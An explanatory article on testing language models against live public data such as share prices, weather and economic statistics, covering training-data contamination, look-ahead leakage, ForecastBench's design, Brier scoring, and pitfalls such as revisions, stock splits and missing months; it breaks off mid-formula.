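# Testing language models on live public data such as stock prices and weather records

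## What live data tests are and what they are meant to prevent

A live data test examines a language model on numbers that did not exist when its developers trained it, such as last night's closing share price, this morning's temperature at an airport, or an inflation figure that a statistics office will publish next week. Researchers more often use fixed benchmarks, which are lists of questions and answers reused for every model. A model may have seen those questions and answers during training, so its score can reflect memory, and it is hard to tell from the score how much.

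### How a model comes to have read its own exam

A language model learns from a very large body of text, much of it copied from the web. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that it gets a little better at predicting each next piece of this text. Post-training then uses example conversations and feedback to turn the model into an assistant. The developer has to stop collecting text for training to finish, and the weights normally don't change after release. The training cutoff is the date after which the training data contains little or no text. A model with a March cutoff and no search tool has no information about a share price from May.

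A model may know about events after its stated training cutoff. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) explain that developers state a cutoff to warn users about stale answers, and that it may cover only pretraining, while post-training adds some later news. In their example, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had an official cutoff of October 2023, reported no record of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When its instructions gave the cutoff as November 2023, it described their meeting of 15 November. Paleka and colleagues do not call this proof, because newspapers had already discussed a possible visit in October and the model could have guessed the day. The release date is a safe limit, because a model with fixed weights cannot contain information about anything that happened after its release.

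*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four routes by which published tests get into training text: a web crawler copies the test's own files; blog posts and teaching materials reproduce the problems; collections of post-training examples include similar questions; or a developer adds the test deliberately to raise the score, which is the only route that requires bad faith. Deleting the original file doesn't help much because, according to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), copies of a new test soon turn up in other repositories, discussion forums and derived datasets.

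The amount of test material in training data can be tiny. *FLUX* (2026), which describes a training corpus, reports screening about 62 million documents for text that overlapped with nine public tests. The screen found 243 such documents, or roughly four in a million, though matching strings of words misses paraphrases and translations. Of the 243, 117 overlapped with a total of 322 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic subjects.

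Models differ greatly in how much leaked test material they reproduce. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) examined four base models, which have been through pretraining only. The experimenters showed each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing past its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test, with their answers, none of which had been in its input. Over many such runs it reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 85.4% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. In one HumanEval problem it kept the original's misspelling "examble". DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA. When the experimenters marked every recited question as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 tests fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and it dropped from first of the four models to last. This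 correction is harsh, since a model may well be able to solve a problem that it also remembers, but such a large change in order makes the original ranking hard to trust.

### Contamination, direct and indirect leakage, and look-ahead leakage

Contamination is the presence of test questions, their answers or closely related information in a model's training data. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a set of recommendations for test builders, includes closely related information because partial answers and neighbouring facts can also make a result unreliable. With numerical data, neighbouring facts are often the main problem.

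*Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two cases. It studies time-series foundation models, which developers pretrain on many numerical series and then use to forecast new ones without further training, but the distinction also applies to language models.

Direct leakage means that the training data included the test series itself. Suppose a model's training data included a share's closing price of €41.20 on 3 March. In the test, the model receives the prices up to 2 March and has to predict the next one. If it answers €41.20, it may have reproduced the price from its training data instead of predicting it. Meyer and colleagues checked 401 datasets against the published accounts of 22 time-series foundation models and found that only 6% had never been used to train any of them.

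Indirect leakage occurs when the training data include a series related to the one being tested. In another invented example, two rain gauges stand four kilometres apart. The test uses gauge A, which recorded 38 mm on 12 June. The training data contain nothing from gauge A, but they include gauge B's reading of 35 mm for that day. If the model then forecasts a downpour at A for 12 June, it will appear skilled at forecasting, even though it could have inferred the rain from B's reading.

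Rodrigo and Ortiz (2024), as described by Meyer and colleagues, ran an experiment of this kind on public transport in Madrid. They trained two forecasting models on bus, road and train figures, without any metro ridership data, and tested both on the metro. One model's training data stopped where the test period began, while the other's continued through it. The mean absolute error (the average size of the miss) was 439.14 for the first model and 248.24 for the second, about 43% lower. Meyer and colleagues then tried a more diluted version on the S&P 500 share index during the crash of early 2020. They extended seven of the 484 training series, all of them other share indices, through that year. The average error up to 1 May fell from about 217 to about 190, and the model with the extra data did better in eight runs out of ten. These were small models built for the purpose, and Meyer and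 colleagues say the size of the effect in big commercial models remains largely unknown.

Look-ahead leakage occurs when information from after the forecast date reaches the model through search results or supplied text. It can happen even if the model learned nothing about the outcome in training. The usual setting is a backtest, in which a model "predicts" past events as of an earlier date. Suppose a model has to predict, as of 5 March, a share's closing price on 10 March, and may read only articles dated 5 March or earlier. An article dated 3 March passes this filter, but its publisher updated it on 10 March with the sentence "the share closed at €47.50 today", so the model can read the price it is supposed to predict.

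Real search engines can return later information even when results are restricted by date. Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese organisation Nihon Hidankyo, with results restricted to January to September 2024, and got a page dated 14 January that featured its Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October. Tan, Parmar and colleagues (2026) had 47 specialists check 500 cases for *LEAF*, a forecasting test that supplies models with news. Automated search had let later information into 43 of them (8.6%). That fell to 8 cases (1.6%), five of them off by a single day, after two language models independently checked each item's date and content and the pipeline discarded whatever they disagreed on.

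### LiveBench and the moving test

Forecasting competitions addressed this problem well before language models made it acute, by keeping the test data unpublished or by scoring entrants on values that didn't exist yet, as the M6 competition did with financial assets. An early general-purpose version for language models was LiveBench, which Colin White, Samuel Dooley and colleagues put online in 2024. It had 18 tasks in six categories, including mathematics, coding and data analysis, with questions drawn from recently released datasets, research papers, news articles and film synopses. Each question had one objective answer, so a program could grade it without a second language model as judge. New questions arrived monthly. *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind claims of record performance, puts the turnover at about a sixth of the questions per month, which renews the whole test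 in roughly half a year.

White and colleagues first called *LiveBench* a "Contamination-Free" benchmark, but by the time of the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025, they had changed the wording in its title to "Contamination-Limited". The later wording is more accurate, because they acknowledged that some coding and mathematics questions dated back to November 2023 and that a limited part of the benchmark was probably contaminated for every recent model. New text can also be about facts that have been widely known for years.

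A live test is one whose builders regularly remake its questions from new data. How new the data must be depends on the models being compared. Meyer and colleagues propose that every test value should be later than the training data of all the models. If one model's training data ends in January and another's in June, only values from July onward are fair to both. If a third model with training data through October is added, only values from November onward can be used.

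### Why numbers

Rebuilding a test every month takes a lot of work if people have to write the questions, but a data feed removes most of that work. Such a feed is a public source that keeps publishing new values, which a program usually reads through an interface (API). Examples include Yahoo Finance for share prices and FRED, the economic database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

Live data feeds produce test questions in bulk. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a live forecasting test, began with 509 questions from Yahoo Finance, 166 from FRED and 52 from DBnomics, a collection of economic and other statistics. The questions follow a fixed template, so a program can fill in new dates, and the question bank updates automatically every night. Pairing questions from the same source ("will both of these happen?") produced more than five million additional questions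 from its datasets.

Each value also comes with a date, so a test builder can check it against a model's training cutoff. *Enhancing Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting in Off-the-Shelf LLMs via Noise Injection* (2025) therefore uses minute-by-minute and hourly stock-market data from May to July 2025, later than the training data of every model it tests. Archives of old series don't allow this check. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) notes that there is no guarantee a model hasn't trained on even the large collections that forecasters rely on.

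Live data also provides the answers needed for grading. If a test asks for tomorrow's closing price, the tester can wait a day and read the correct value, called the ground truth, from the next row of data. No expert has to judge the answer. Economic statistics are less convenient because agencies revise them. A number that is very easy to collect can also be nearly impossible to predict. Share prices are the obvious example, since traders have usually acted on public news before a model reads it.

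### What the tests ask for

Test builders use live numbers in four main ways, and the table below gives an example question for each. The forecasting question is one of 100 ForecastBench questions reused in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025). The trading question follows a design in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The other two are made up.

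| Task | Sample question | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|
| Read a supplied table | Here are yesterday's hourly temperatures at an airport. Between which two readings was the drop largest? | A calculation on the table |
| Fetch a current value | What is the latest published US unemployment rate? | The newest value in the feed |
| Forecast an unpublished value | How likely is it that Clermont-Ferrand airport will be warmer on 15 December 2024 than on 8 December? | The temperatures measured on the two days |
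| Trade on a forecast | Which range will the next US inflation figure fall in? Put $1 on it. | Profit or loss after publication |

In reading and fetching tests, the answer exists while the model works, but in forecasting and trading tests it doesn't yet. *FinDeepForecast* (2026) makes the same distinction between "time-insensitive" and "time-sensitive" live tests. The distinction matters because memory helps the model differently in each kind.

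In a reading task, the prompt contains everything the model needs. If the table is old and famous, though, a model might recall a figure that it failed to find in the rows, and the grader would not notice. Using fresh data prevents this. In a fetching task, memory mostly hurts because the remembered value is out of date, but a model can still answer correctly from memory if the number seldom changes, such as an interest rate that a central bank has held for eight months.

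In forecasting, memory is decisive if the "future" lies before the model's training cutoff. A later section discusses evidence that models remember past prices. A model cannot have memorized a truly unpublished value because, as Karger and colleagues put it, the outcome cannot be in any training data "by construction". The model can still use general knowledge, such as how warm Clermont-Ferrand usually is in December, as any sensible forecaster would.

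Once a figure is published, a model with web search can look it up instead of forecasting it, so a test that closes even an hour late measures web search. Zhao and colleagues had models with web search estimate sixteen US economic figures every hour until the official release. As a check, they continued the estimates for five days afterwards, and the estimates jumped to the published numbers.

All of this also applies to trading, where results depend on price as well. In the design by Zhao and colleagues, each hourly estimate is treated as a simulated $1 bet on the range that contains it. The bet buys 1/*p* contracts, where *p* is the price of a contract that pays $1 if the range is right. At a price of $0.25, a correct bet returns $4, a profit of $3. At $0.80, it returns $1.25, a profit of only 25 cents, because traders already considered that result likely. In a backtest, a model that has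 memorized which shares rose sharply can make large profits without any judgement.

### The Brier score and the naive baseline

When the answer is a probability, test builders usually grade it with the Brier score, (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. For a forecast of 80%:

- the event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
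- it doesn't happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens. Lower scores are better, and the scoring rule rewards honesty. If the event's true probability is *q*, a forecast *f* scores (*f* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*) on average, which is smallest when *f* equals *q*. Someone who believes the chance is 70% can expect a score of 0.21 if they forecast 70% and 0.30 if they forecast 100%.

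Leaderboards weaken the incentive to give calibrated forecasts, because they reward first place and a good average score may not win it. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster in 2023 answering many questions about US politics in 2025, when either candidate is equally likely to win the presidential election. A forecaster who picks one winner and answers every question as if that result were certain has a half chance of an excellent score and a half chance of a terrible one, while a calibrated forecaster will almost never finish first.

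A score alone is weak evidence of skill, so builders compare it with the score of a naive baseline, a forecast that needs no skill. Tan and colleagues use two baselines for numerical series: repeating the last value (for hourly data, the last 24 hours) and giving the historical average. For yes-or-no questions, the simplest baseline is a flat 50%, but it is often too easy to beat. If a weather station records heavy rain on 2% of days, forecasting 2% every day scores about 0.02 by the formula above, so a model with a Brier score of 0.05 on that station does worse than this constant forecast.

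Share price forecasts can also look accurate while being worse than simply repeating the last price. If a share closes at €52.10 one day and €52.40 the next, a model that forecast €51.90 for the second day is off by less than 1%, but repeating the previous price would have missed by only 30 cents, against the model's 50. *PriceSeer* (2026), a live test of stock prediction, reports "low relative errors" for the best models, but this means very little without the error of the last-value forecast for comparison.

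## How a test is built from a public data feed

ForecastBench is easy to follow from start to finish because the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, publishes its code, questions and forecasts. Every day at midnight UTC, a program collects new values from the feeds, adds questions to a bank and scores the forecasts whose dates have arrived. Every two weeks, it issues a round of questions from the bank for models to answer.

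### Choosing a feed and keeping a copy

A suitable feed publishes on a regular schedule, is likely to still be running when the answers come due, and lets testers reuse its numbers. Karger and colleagues chose five. Of the 4,375 questions in their original bank, 3,220 came from ACLED, a database of conflict and protest around the world, and 428 came from Wikipedia. The rest were the Yahoo Finance, FRED and DBnomics questions already mentioned. The DBnomics questions are about temperatures at French weather stations, and the Wikipedia questions include some on chess players' ratings. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an outside analysis of the leaderboard, lists the same five feeds in August 2026. By then, the institute had announced updated dataset questions for the autumn.

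A random draw would consist mostly of ACLED questions, so the program takes an equal number from each source. This uses up the small feeds quickly. Each round now contains 250 questions from data feeds, or 50 per feed. DBnomics, which supplies the French weather questions, originally had only 52 questions, so unless it has added more, nearly all of them appear in every round.

A feed's operator can correct or delete old values, so testers need their own dated copy if they want to show later which numbers a model received. Nicolaysen (2026) took unusual care over this in *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines*, which compares three time-series foundation models with two older methods at forecasting the carbon intensity of electricity (the greenhouse gases emitted per kilowatt-hour) in nine Nordic price zones, up to 96 hours ahead. Nicolaysen downloaded the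 2026 data on 2 November between 07:12 and 07:28 UTC, hashed the raw files and registered the hashes with a public timestamping service. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and changing a single digit in the file changes the code. Anyone who holds the file can check that it existed when its hash was registered and that nobody has altered it since.

### Filling the template and freezing the question

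In ForecastBench's weather template, the model estimates how likely it is that a station's daily average temperature will be higher on a later date than on the day the forecast is due. In one ACLED template, it forecasts whether the number of protests in a country will rise by at least 10%. For each question the model gives up to eight forecasts, for dates from seven days to ten years ahead.

Questions written this way are repetitive but rarely unclear. Karger and colleagues had a small language model, GPT-4o mini, screen the whole bank for badly formed questions, and all 4,375 template questions passed. Nearly everything it removed came from Manifold Markets, a prediction site where users write their own questions. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* objects that recurring feeds such as weather and share prices limit the variety of a test, and describes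 a system in which language models write the questions and later look up the answers. The system produced 1,499 questions, about 96% of them clear and checkable, and resolved about 95% correctly. At that rate, roughly 75 entries in the answer key would be wrong. That many errors is acceptable for the sake of variety in some tests, but it makes two models with similar scores hard to compare.

After choosing the questions for a round, the program freezes them by saving each question's wording, the rule for settling the answer, and the series' latest value with an explanation of what that value means. It does this ten days before forecasts are due because the organisers also survey human forecasters, who need time to answer.

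Ten days is long enough for the frozen value to become outdated. The other half of each round comes from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, where the frozen value is the crowd's probability when the question was frozen. Dominus found that, across 3,175 resolved questions of this kind, the frozen probabilities had an average Brier score of 0.0843, compared with 0.0767 for the same platforms' probabilities on the due date. A model that can look up current values therefore has a modest advantage over one that sees only the frozen value.

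### Collecting answers, waiting and scoring

Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, give the timetable for a round, counted from the day forecasts are due:

| Day | What the organisers do |
|---|---|
| −10 | Draw 500 questions from the bank |
| 0, at 00:00 UTC | Publish the questions |
| 0, at 23:59 UTC | Stop accepting forecasts |
| 1 | Publish every team's forecasts |
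| 14 | Begin scoring |
| 50 | Add the model to the main leaderboard |

The window is limited to one day so that teams have little time to game the questions and people cannot answer them all by hand. If a model skips a question from a data feed, the program enters a forecast of 50% for it, so a team cannot raise its score by answering only the easy questions.

The earliest forecasts from data feeds are for day 7, but scoring starts on day 14, presumably to give the feeds time to publish. The final answers for the July 2024 round are due in July 2034, but when Karger and colleagues described the project, it had funding until mid-2027.

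To resolve a question, the program reads the required values from the feed and records 1 for yes or 0 for no. It uses the latest available data, so a later revision can change an answer. It then computes the Brier score. Since March 2026 the leaderboard has converted difficulty-adjusted average scores to a "Brier Index" equal to 100 × (1 − √*B*), where *B* is the adjusted score. Without the adjustment, a score of 0.25 becomes 50 and a score of 0.04 becomes 80. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes the results, an uninformed guess scores 50.

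Outsiders can use the archive to check all this. Dominus downloaded 2,065 forecast files from 33 rounds and recalculated the market scores using only the organisers' published code and data. On 4 March 2026, the archive's leaderboard file switched from Brier scores, where lower is better, to the index, where higher is better. The column names stayed the same, so a plot that spans that date will be wrong unless it accounts for the change.

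### Two questions from raw record to score

One published weather question is about Abbeville, in northern France. The dates and the frozen value below are real, while the forecast and the later temperatures are invented.

1. On 12 July 2024, the program freezes the question with the station's latest daily average, 17.95 °C.
2. The question asks how likely it is that 28 July will be warmer than 21 July.
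3. On 21 July, a model answers 40%.
4. The feed later shows 19.2 °C for 21 July and 20.6 °C for 28 July.
5. The outcome is 1, so the Brier score is (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36.

The frozen 17.95 °C is background information. The threshold is the average temperature on 21 July, which the weather service has not yet published when the model answers. The model has to compare two unknown temperatures a week apart in the same season, so a forecast near 50% is sensible.

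The same question also covers 17 January 2025. Because January is colder than July in France, a model can answer 1%, which scores 0.0001 if the January day is colder. Basic knowledge of the seasons, with no forecasting skill, is therefore enough to beat a constant 50% answer by a wide margin this far ahead. A better naive baseline would be how often, in past years, a mid-January day in Abbeville was warmer than a late-July one.

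Every detail in the share-price question is invented, including the company, Tarnwick. ForecastBench rounds fall on Sundays, when stock exchanges are closed, so this template uses the last closing price on or before each date.

1. On 12 July, the program saves Thursday's closing price, €61.20.
2. The question asks how likely it is that the price for 28 July will be higher than the price for 21 July.
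3. On 21 July, a model answers 52%.
4. The feed shows €58.00 for Friday 19 July and €59.10 for Friday 26 July.
5. The price rose, so the outcome is 1 and the score is (0.52 − 1)² = 0.2304.

If the template had read "higher than the last recorded value", the answer would have been no, because €59.10 is below €61.20. A loosely worded template can reverse the answers to a batch of questions.

A score of 0.2304 is slightly better than the 0.25 for a flat 50% forecast, but it is almost no evidence of skill. Suppose the chance of a rise really is 52% and the model always forecasts 52%. Its expected score is 0.2496, which is 0.0004 better than the flat forecast's. On any single question, however, the two scores differ by about 0.02 in one direction or the other. To detect the advantage by the usual standard of two standard errors, a tester would need around 10,000 independent questions. With 50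 share questions every two weeks and one forecast for each, that takes nearly eight years. In practice it would take longer, because shares tend to rise and fall together, so the questions are not independent.

### Three grades of freshness

Testers use "fresh data" to mean three different guarantees. The weakest is that the data come from after the model's stated training cutoff. *Enhancing Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting in Off-the-Shelf LLMs via Noise Injection* relies on this guarantee for its 2025 stock-market data. But Paleka and colleagues showed that post-training can add information from after that cutoff.

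Some developers don't state a training cutoff. Mistral AI discloses neither the training data nor a cutoff in its repository for Timestral, a family of time-series models that includes two of the three models in Nicolaysen's study. Nicolaysen therefore labels the results on data from 2025 "contamination not ruled out".

Using only data from after the model's public release gives a stronger guarantee that the model has not seen them. Mistral released Timestral on 15 October 2026, and Nicolaysen ran a second test using only forecasts starting from 16 October. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the tester also has to know that the developer has not updated it under the same name.

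Nicolaysen produced the forecasts for this second test after the 96 hours being forecast had passed. This creates a different risk, that someone who can already see the outcomes will try several settings and keep the one that happens to work. To guard against this, Nicolaysen timestamped the study design and analysis code before running any foundation model on the real data.

The strongest guarantee comes from logging a forecast before the outcome exists. Nicolaysen has set up a program to do this every day. It runs a few hours after midnight UTC and forecasts the 96 hours that began at midnight, so most of the values are still unknown. The first few hours of each forecast don't meet the standard because those outcomes already exist, although the model receives no data from after midnight. ForecastBench meets the standard for every forecast because it accepts forecasts only before its questions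 resolve.

Fresher data usually means less data, which makes differences between models harder to detect. In Nicolaysen's 2025 test, which had 361 starting days, all three foundation models beat both older methods, with average errors 0.95 to 1.35 percentage points lower. The test could reliably detect a difference of about 0.41 points. The post-release test had only 14 starting days. The advantage was similar, at 0.73 to 1.33 points, but the test could reliably detect only differences of at least 2.99 points, so Nicolaysen reported the result as "not determined". The similar advantage is weak evidence that contamination doesn't explain the 2025 result, but two weeks of data is too little to settle the question.

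*LLM Processes* (Requeima, Bronskill and colleagues, 2024) used 86 days of recent London weather to test a method of getting numerical forecasts from ordinary language models. In one comparison, the researchers gave Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, up to 50 weather readings and asked it to forecast more. Their method had lower errors than LLMTime, an earlier way of presenting numbers to a language model as text, and the difference grew as they gave the model fewer readings. The models' developers had not disclosed their training data, so the researchers had to take precautions against leakage. Whether or not the models had seen the data in training, the test was a backtest, because the weather had already happened when the researchers ran it.

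### What a live test costs

A team using ForecastBench waits two weeks for its first results and seven weeks for a place on the leaderboard, while anyone can run a fixed benchmark on a new model and get a score in an afternoon. The seven-week wait is long given that developers release new models every few months.

Test builders may also need permission to use the data. Karger and colleagues needed explicit permission from Manifold and from Metaculus, another forecasting platform, because both sites prohibit others from redistributing their content. Of the five data feeds, DBnomics has an open licence and the terms of the other four allow this use. ACLED's staff also gave their approval.

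Nicolaysen publishes the carbon-intensity series and hashes of the raw electricity data used to calculate it, but not the raw data itself. If the source later corrects a value, someone who downloads the data again will find that the hash no longer matches, but they won't be able to recover the original file from the hash.

The interfaces that supply the data can also break. The code published by Karger and colleagues has a separate collection program for each feed. The Yahoo Finance program depends on yfinance, a free package that Yahoo does not maintain, and the programs for Yahoo, FRED and Wikipedia all include a tool for extracting data from web pages. A site redesign can stop such a program even when the numbers are fine. Someone then has to notice and repair it, which is maintenance a fixed benchmark does not need.

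Nobody can fully repeat a live test, and this is its hardest drawback to avoid. If a researcher wants to know in December how a model from the previous year would have done on the March questions, the model can't have normal search access because the outcomes are now on the web. The developer may also have withdrawn the model. The researcher could give the old model new questions instead, but then two models tested a year apart have faced different questions. *An Open Benchmark for Evaluating Time Series Forecasting Methods across Financial Markets* (2026), published by the US Office of Financial Research, argues that a fair comparison requires the same data for every method. A live test meets this requirement only within a round, except to the extent that statistical adjustments make up for differences in difficulty between rounds.

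Comparisons with human forecasters suffer most, because people are expensive. For the July 2024 round, the organisers guaranteed 39 expert forecasters $1,000 each, or $39,000 before bonuses. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) says that models now answer different questions than those experts did, so the comparison is partly an extrapolation. This is accurate, though Good Judgment sells human forecasting and has an interest in the result.

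Even a conventional statistical method can be hard to rerun exactly. Nicolaysen repeated an earlier forecast for one Norwegian zone using the same code and data, but the fitting procedure stopped after one step instead of 22. Nicolaysen never found out why, though the average error hardly changed (2.460% against 2.466%).

### Saved, private and synthetic tests

Testers can make a forecasting test repeatable by saving web pages along with the questions. The forecasting company FutureSearch has released 1,417 questions with web pages that it collected in advance. Models search this collection instead of the live web, so a tester can run the same test on two models months apart. FutureSearch also says that very few of its questions can be answered well by extending a past trend. The January temperature in Abbeville, by contrast, can be predicted well that way. The outcomes will eventually appear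 in the training data of later models, and for those models the collection will be like any other fixed benchmark.

A private test keeps its questions secret. The tester can reuse them for years and get a score immediately, and developers can't train on questions they have never seen. But outsiders can't inspect the questions for mistakes and have to trust whoever holds them. The questions are also hard to keep secret, because testing a model on its developer's servers means sending them there.

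Secrecy has one advantage over ForecastBench's openness. Good Judgment objects that developers now know the form and source of every dataset question and can "teach to the test". They could, for example, train a model on decades of French temperature records. The model would still have to forecast temperatures that nobody has measured yet, so a better score would reflect a real ability. But that ability might be very narrow, and readers of the leaderboard could mistake it for general forecasting ability.

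Synthetic tests avoid both waiting for data and licensing it, because the tester generates the data. Requeima and colleagues ran synthetic tests alongside their weather test. In one, they used a known formula to generate 100 small datasets at random, each with 50 example points and one point to predict. With Llama-2-7B, their method had an average error of 0.836, compared with 3.137 for an earlier prompting method. The model may have encountered the formula in training, but it can't have memorized points that were randomly generated for the test. The tester can also generate more datasets whenever they are needed.

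Unlabelled points from a formula give a language model no chance to use its general knowledge. Requeima and colleagues wanted to forecast with language models because these models have learned facts that are hard to build into a statistical method, such as that prices rarely fall below zero or that some sensors stop at a maximum reading. Testing that knowledge requires numbers that measure something real.

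## Where the correct answers come from and how they go wrong

Testers who use a public feed depend on whoever measures, processes and publishes the numbers, whereas with synthetic data they know the right answer because a program made it. A number can change after publication or never appear, and two feeds can give different values for the same place and day. Any of these problems can give a good forecast a bad score, and because a program does the grading, the error might go unnoticed.

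### Revised economic figures

Statistical agencies publish a first estimate before all their data is in, and revise it later. Agyekum and Obese (2026), in *Forecasting in the Fog*, give the example of US economic growth in the first quarter of 2022. The Bureau of Economic Analysis put it at −1.4% on 28 April, −1.5% on 26 May and −1.6% on 29 June. Suppose a model had given a 20% chance that growth would be −1.5% or lower. Its Brier score would have been 0.04 under the April estimate, which made the correct answer no, and 0.64 under the May and June estimates, which made it yes.

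ALFRED, a companion archive to FRED, keeps the earlier versions and stores each value with the date it became public. To find what a forecaster could have known on a particular day, a tester takes the latest version published on or before that day. For 10 June 2022, that is −1.5%. The earliest version is the first release.

Agyekum and Obese used ALFRED to compare first releases since 2000 with current values. The changes below are in percentage points of year-over-year growth.

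| Series | Average versions per value | Standard deviation of change | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer prices (CPI) | 5.0 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Jobs on company payrolls | 12.9 | 0.40 | 1.03 |
| Consumer spending prices (PCE) | 10.7 | 3.18 | 11.15 |
| Real GDP | 10.3 | 4.51 | 15.13 |

The first column, which Agyekum and Obese call a count of revisions, seems to include the original release, because a Treasury yield spread that never changes after publication has a count of one. Monthly values of the unemployment rate have fewer than two versions on average, and 42% have never been revised.

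Revisions hardly change CPI inflation, but news reports usually give it to one decimal place, so a revision of 0.1 percentage points can change the answer to a question such as "will inflation be at least 3.0%?" The series in the table is seasonally adjusted, and most of its revisions come from new estimates of the seasonal pattern. The unadjusted index is normally final when it comes out, so it is the better choice for a test.

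The 15.13-point change in GDP growth is probably not a real revision. Agyekum and Obese link it to a 2023 benchmark update, a periodic overhaul of the national accounts. Such updates can also change the base year, the year whose prices statisticians use to express real GDP. Suppose real GDP is 100 one year and 102 the next, but the agency switches to newer, higher prices in between and publishes the second figure as 111. Dividing the second year's first release by the first year's gives growth of 11%. Once the agency converts both years to the new prices, growth is 2%, so comparing the two growth rates gives a false revision of −9 points.

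The averages fit this explanation. A later base year raises real GDP figures but lowers a price index, so the false revisions should be negative for GDP and positive for PCE prices, and the average changes are −1.8 and +1.4 points. Someone would also have noticed a true error of 15 points in annual growth at the time, because it is the difference between a boom and a depression. The same mistake can enter a live test if a program saves a GDP figure in old prices and compares it years later with one in new prices.

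Testers have to choose which version of a revised figure counts as correct. Karger and colleagues describe how ForecastBench keeps rescoring old forecasts against the latest data, so a forecast that looked good in autumn can have a worse score in spring. The latest figure is usually closer to the truth, since the agency has more data by then. But the first release doesn't change, and it is the number people try to predict when they forecast an announcement. FinDendro, a test of what models remember about past figures, scores answers against first releases (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*).

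The version also matters for a model's input data. Agyekum and Obese ran eight inflation-forecasting methods twice, once on the figures available at the time and once on revised figures, and graded both runs against revised inflation. Most differences were small. Repeating the latest inflation rate as the three-month-ahead forecast gave an error of 0.809 points with the original figures and 0.805 with the revised ones. The largest gap was for a linear regression with nine inputs, forecasting twelve months ahead, whose error fell from 2.17 with the original figures to 1.78 with the revised ones. Apart from one comparison that they discard as a numerical fault, none of the 24 differences was statistically significant. But with only about 200 overlapping forecasts per comparison, the test could easily have missed a real effect. Giving a model only the versions that existed on the forecast date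 takes little extra work.

### Splits, dividends and closed exchanges

Share price archives change even when the original prices were recorded correctly. When a company splits its shares two for one, each shareholder has twice as many shares, each worth about half as much. Data providers then halve all the earlier prices so that a chart doesn't show a crash on the day of the split.

A stock split can flip the answer to a question about whether a price will rise if the program saved the earlier price before the split. Suppose Tarnwick, the invented company from the previous section, closes at €60.00 on a Monday, splits two for one on Wednesday, and closes at €31.50 the following Monday. A program that compares €31.50 with the saved €60.00 records a fall, although the price rose 5% from the split-adjusted €30.00.

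| How the program gets the prices | First Monday | Second Monday | Did the price rise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saves the first before the split, reads the second after it | €60.00 | €31.50 | No |
| Reads both after the split | €30.00 | €31.50 | Yes |

A shareholder has gained 5%, so the correct answer is yes. Companies with very low share prices sometimes merge ten shares into one. If the price then goes from €2.00 to €18.00, a program that doesn't adjust for the change records a ninefold rise, although shareholders have lost 10%.

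To undo the adjustment, a tester multiplies the archived price by the ratio of every later split. If Tarnwick also splits three for one the next year, the archive will show €10.00 for the first Monday, and 10 × 3 × 2 gives back the original €60.00. The tester needs to undo the adjustment if a question names an amount ("will it close above €58?") or if the tester wants the price people saw at the time, as Qian and colleagues do. For a question about a rise or fall, reading both prices from the same download is enough.

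Dividends are harder because adjusted and unadjusted prices can give different answers that are both correct. Suppose a share closes at €100, pays a dividend of €2 and closes the next day at €99. The price has fallen, but an archive that adjusts for dividends multiplies the earlier price by 1 − 2/100, which gives €98, and so shows a rise. The fall is the correct answer to a question about the share's price, and the rise is correct for one about the investor's total return. Yahoo Finance lists one closing price adjusted for splits and another adjusted for both splits and dividends, so a tester has to specify which column to use. The dividend-adjusted column is a poor choice for questions with a fixed threshold because every new dividend lowers all the earlier prices in it.

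A program that uses the last closing price on or before each date, as ForecastBench does, can also end up comparing a price with itself when an exchange is closed. For example, the Paris exchange was closed for Easter from Friday 3 April to Monday 6 April 2026. If a question asks whether a Paris share will be higher on that Monday than on that Friday, both values are Thursday's closing price, so the answer is certain to be no. A model that checks the calendar can answer 0% and get a perfect score. The New York exchange was open that Monday, so the answer to the same question about an American share was not certain in advance.

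### The missing month

The US government shutdown of autumn 2025 left gaps in two of the most closely watched economic series. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) did not survey households for October and decided not to do so retroactively, so that month has no unemployment rate. Mutikani (2025), in *Delayed US employment, CPI reports are due this week, with many gaps*, calls it the first gap in that series. BLS counts jobs on company payrolls in a separate survey, and it published the October count with November's in mid-December. If a test had asked for "the latest jobs figure on 1 December", the answer would have been September's figure.

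BLS also cancelled the October inflation report. It later published October values for a few price indexes that don't depend on surveys, but never issued an overall index for that month. Where an October value was missing, BLS also left out the one-month change for November, which is measured from October.

BLS explains that its data interface shows a dash in place of the missing October value. A program that converts the dash to zero will record a 100% fall in prices, while one that fills the gap with September's value will show no change in prices for October.

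Other feeds don't have a gap. CRSP (2025), a supplier of financial research data, put 325.604 in its CPI series for October. The number comes from the US Treasury's *Treasury uses Index Contingency Provisions for Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities*, because the government needs a monthly index to calculate what it owes on inflation-linked bonds. The Treasury started from September's index and added one month of average growth:

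October = September × (September ÷ September of the previous year)^(1/12)

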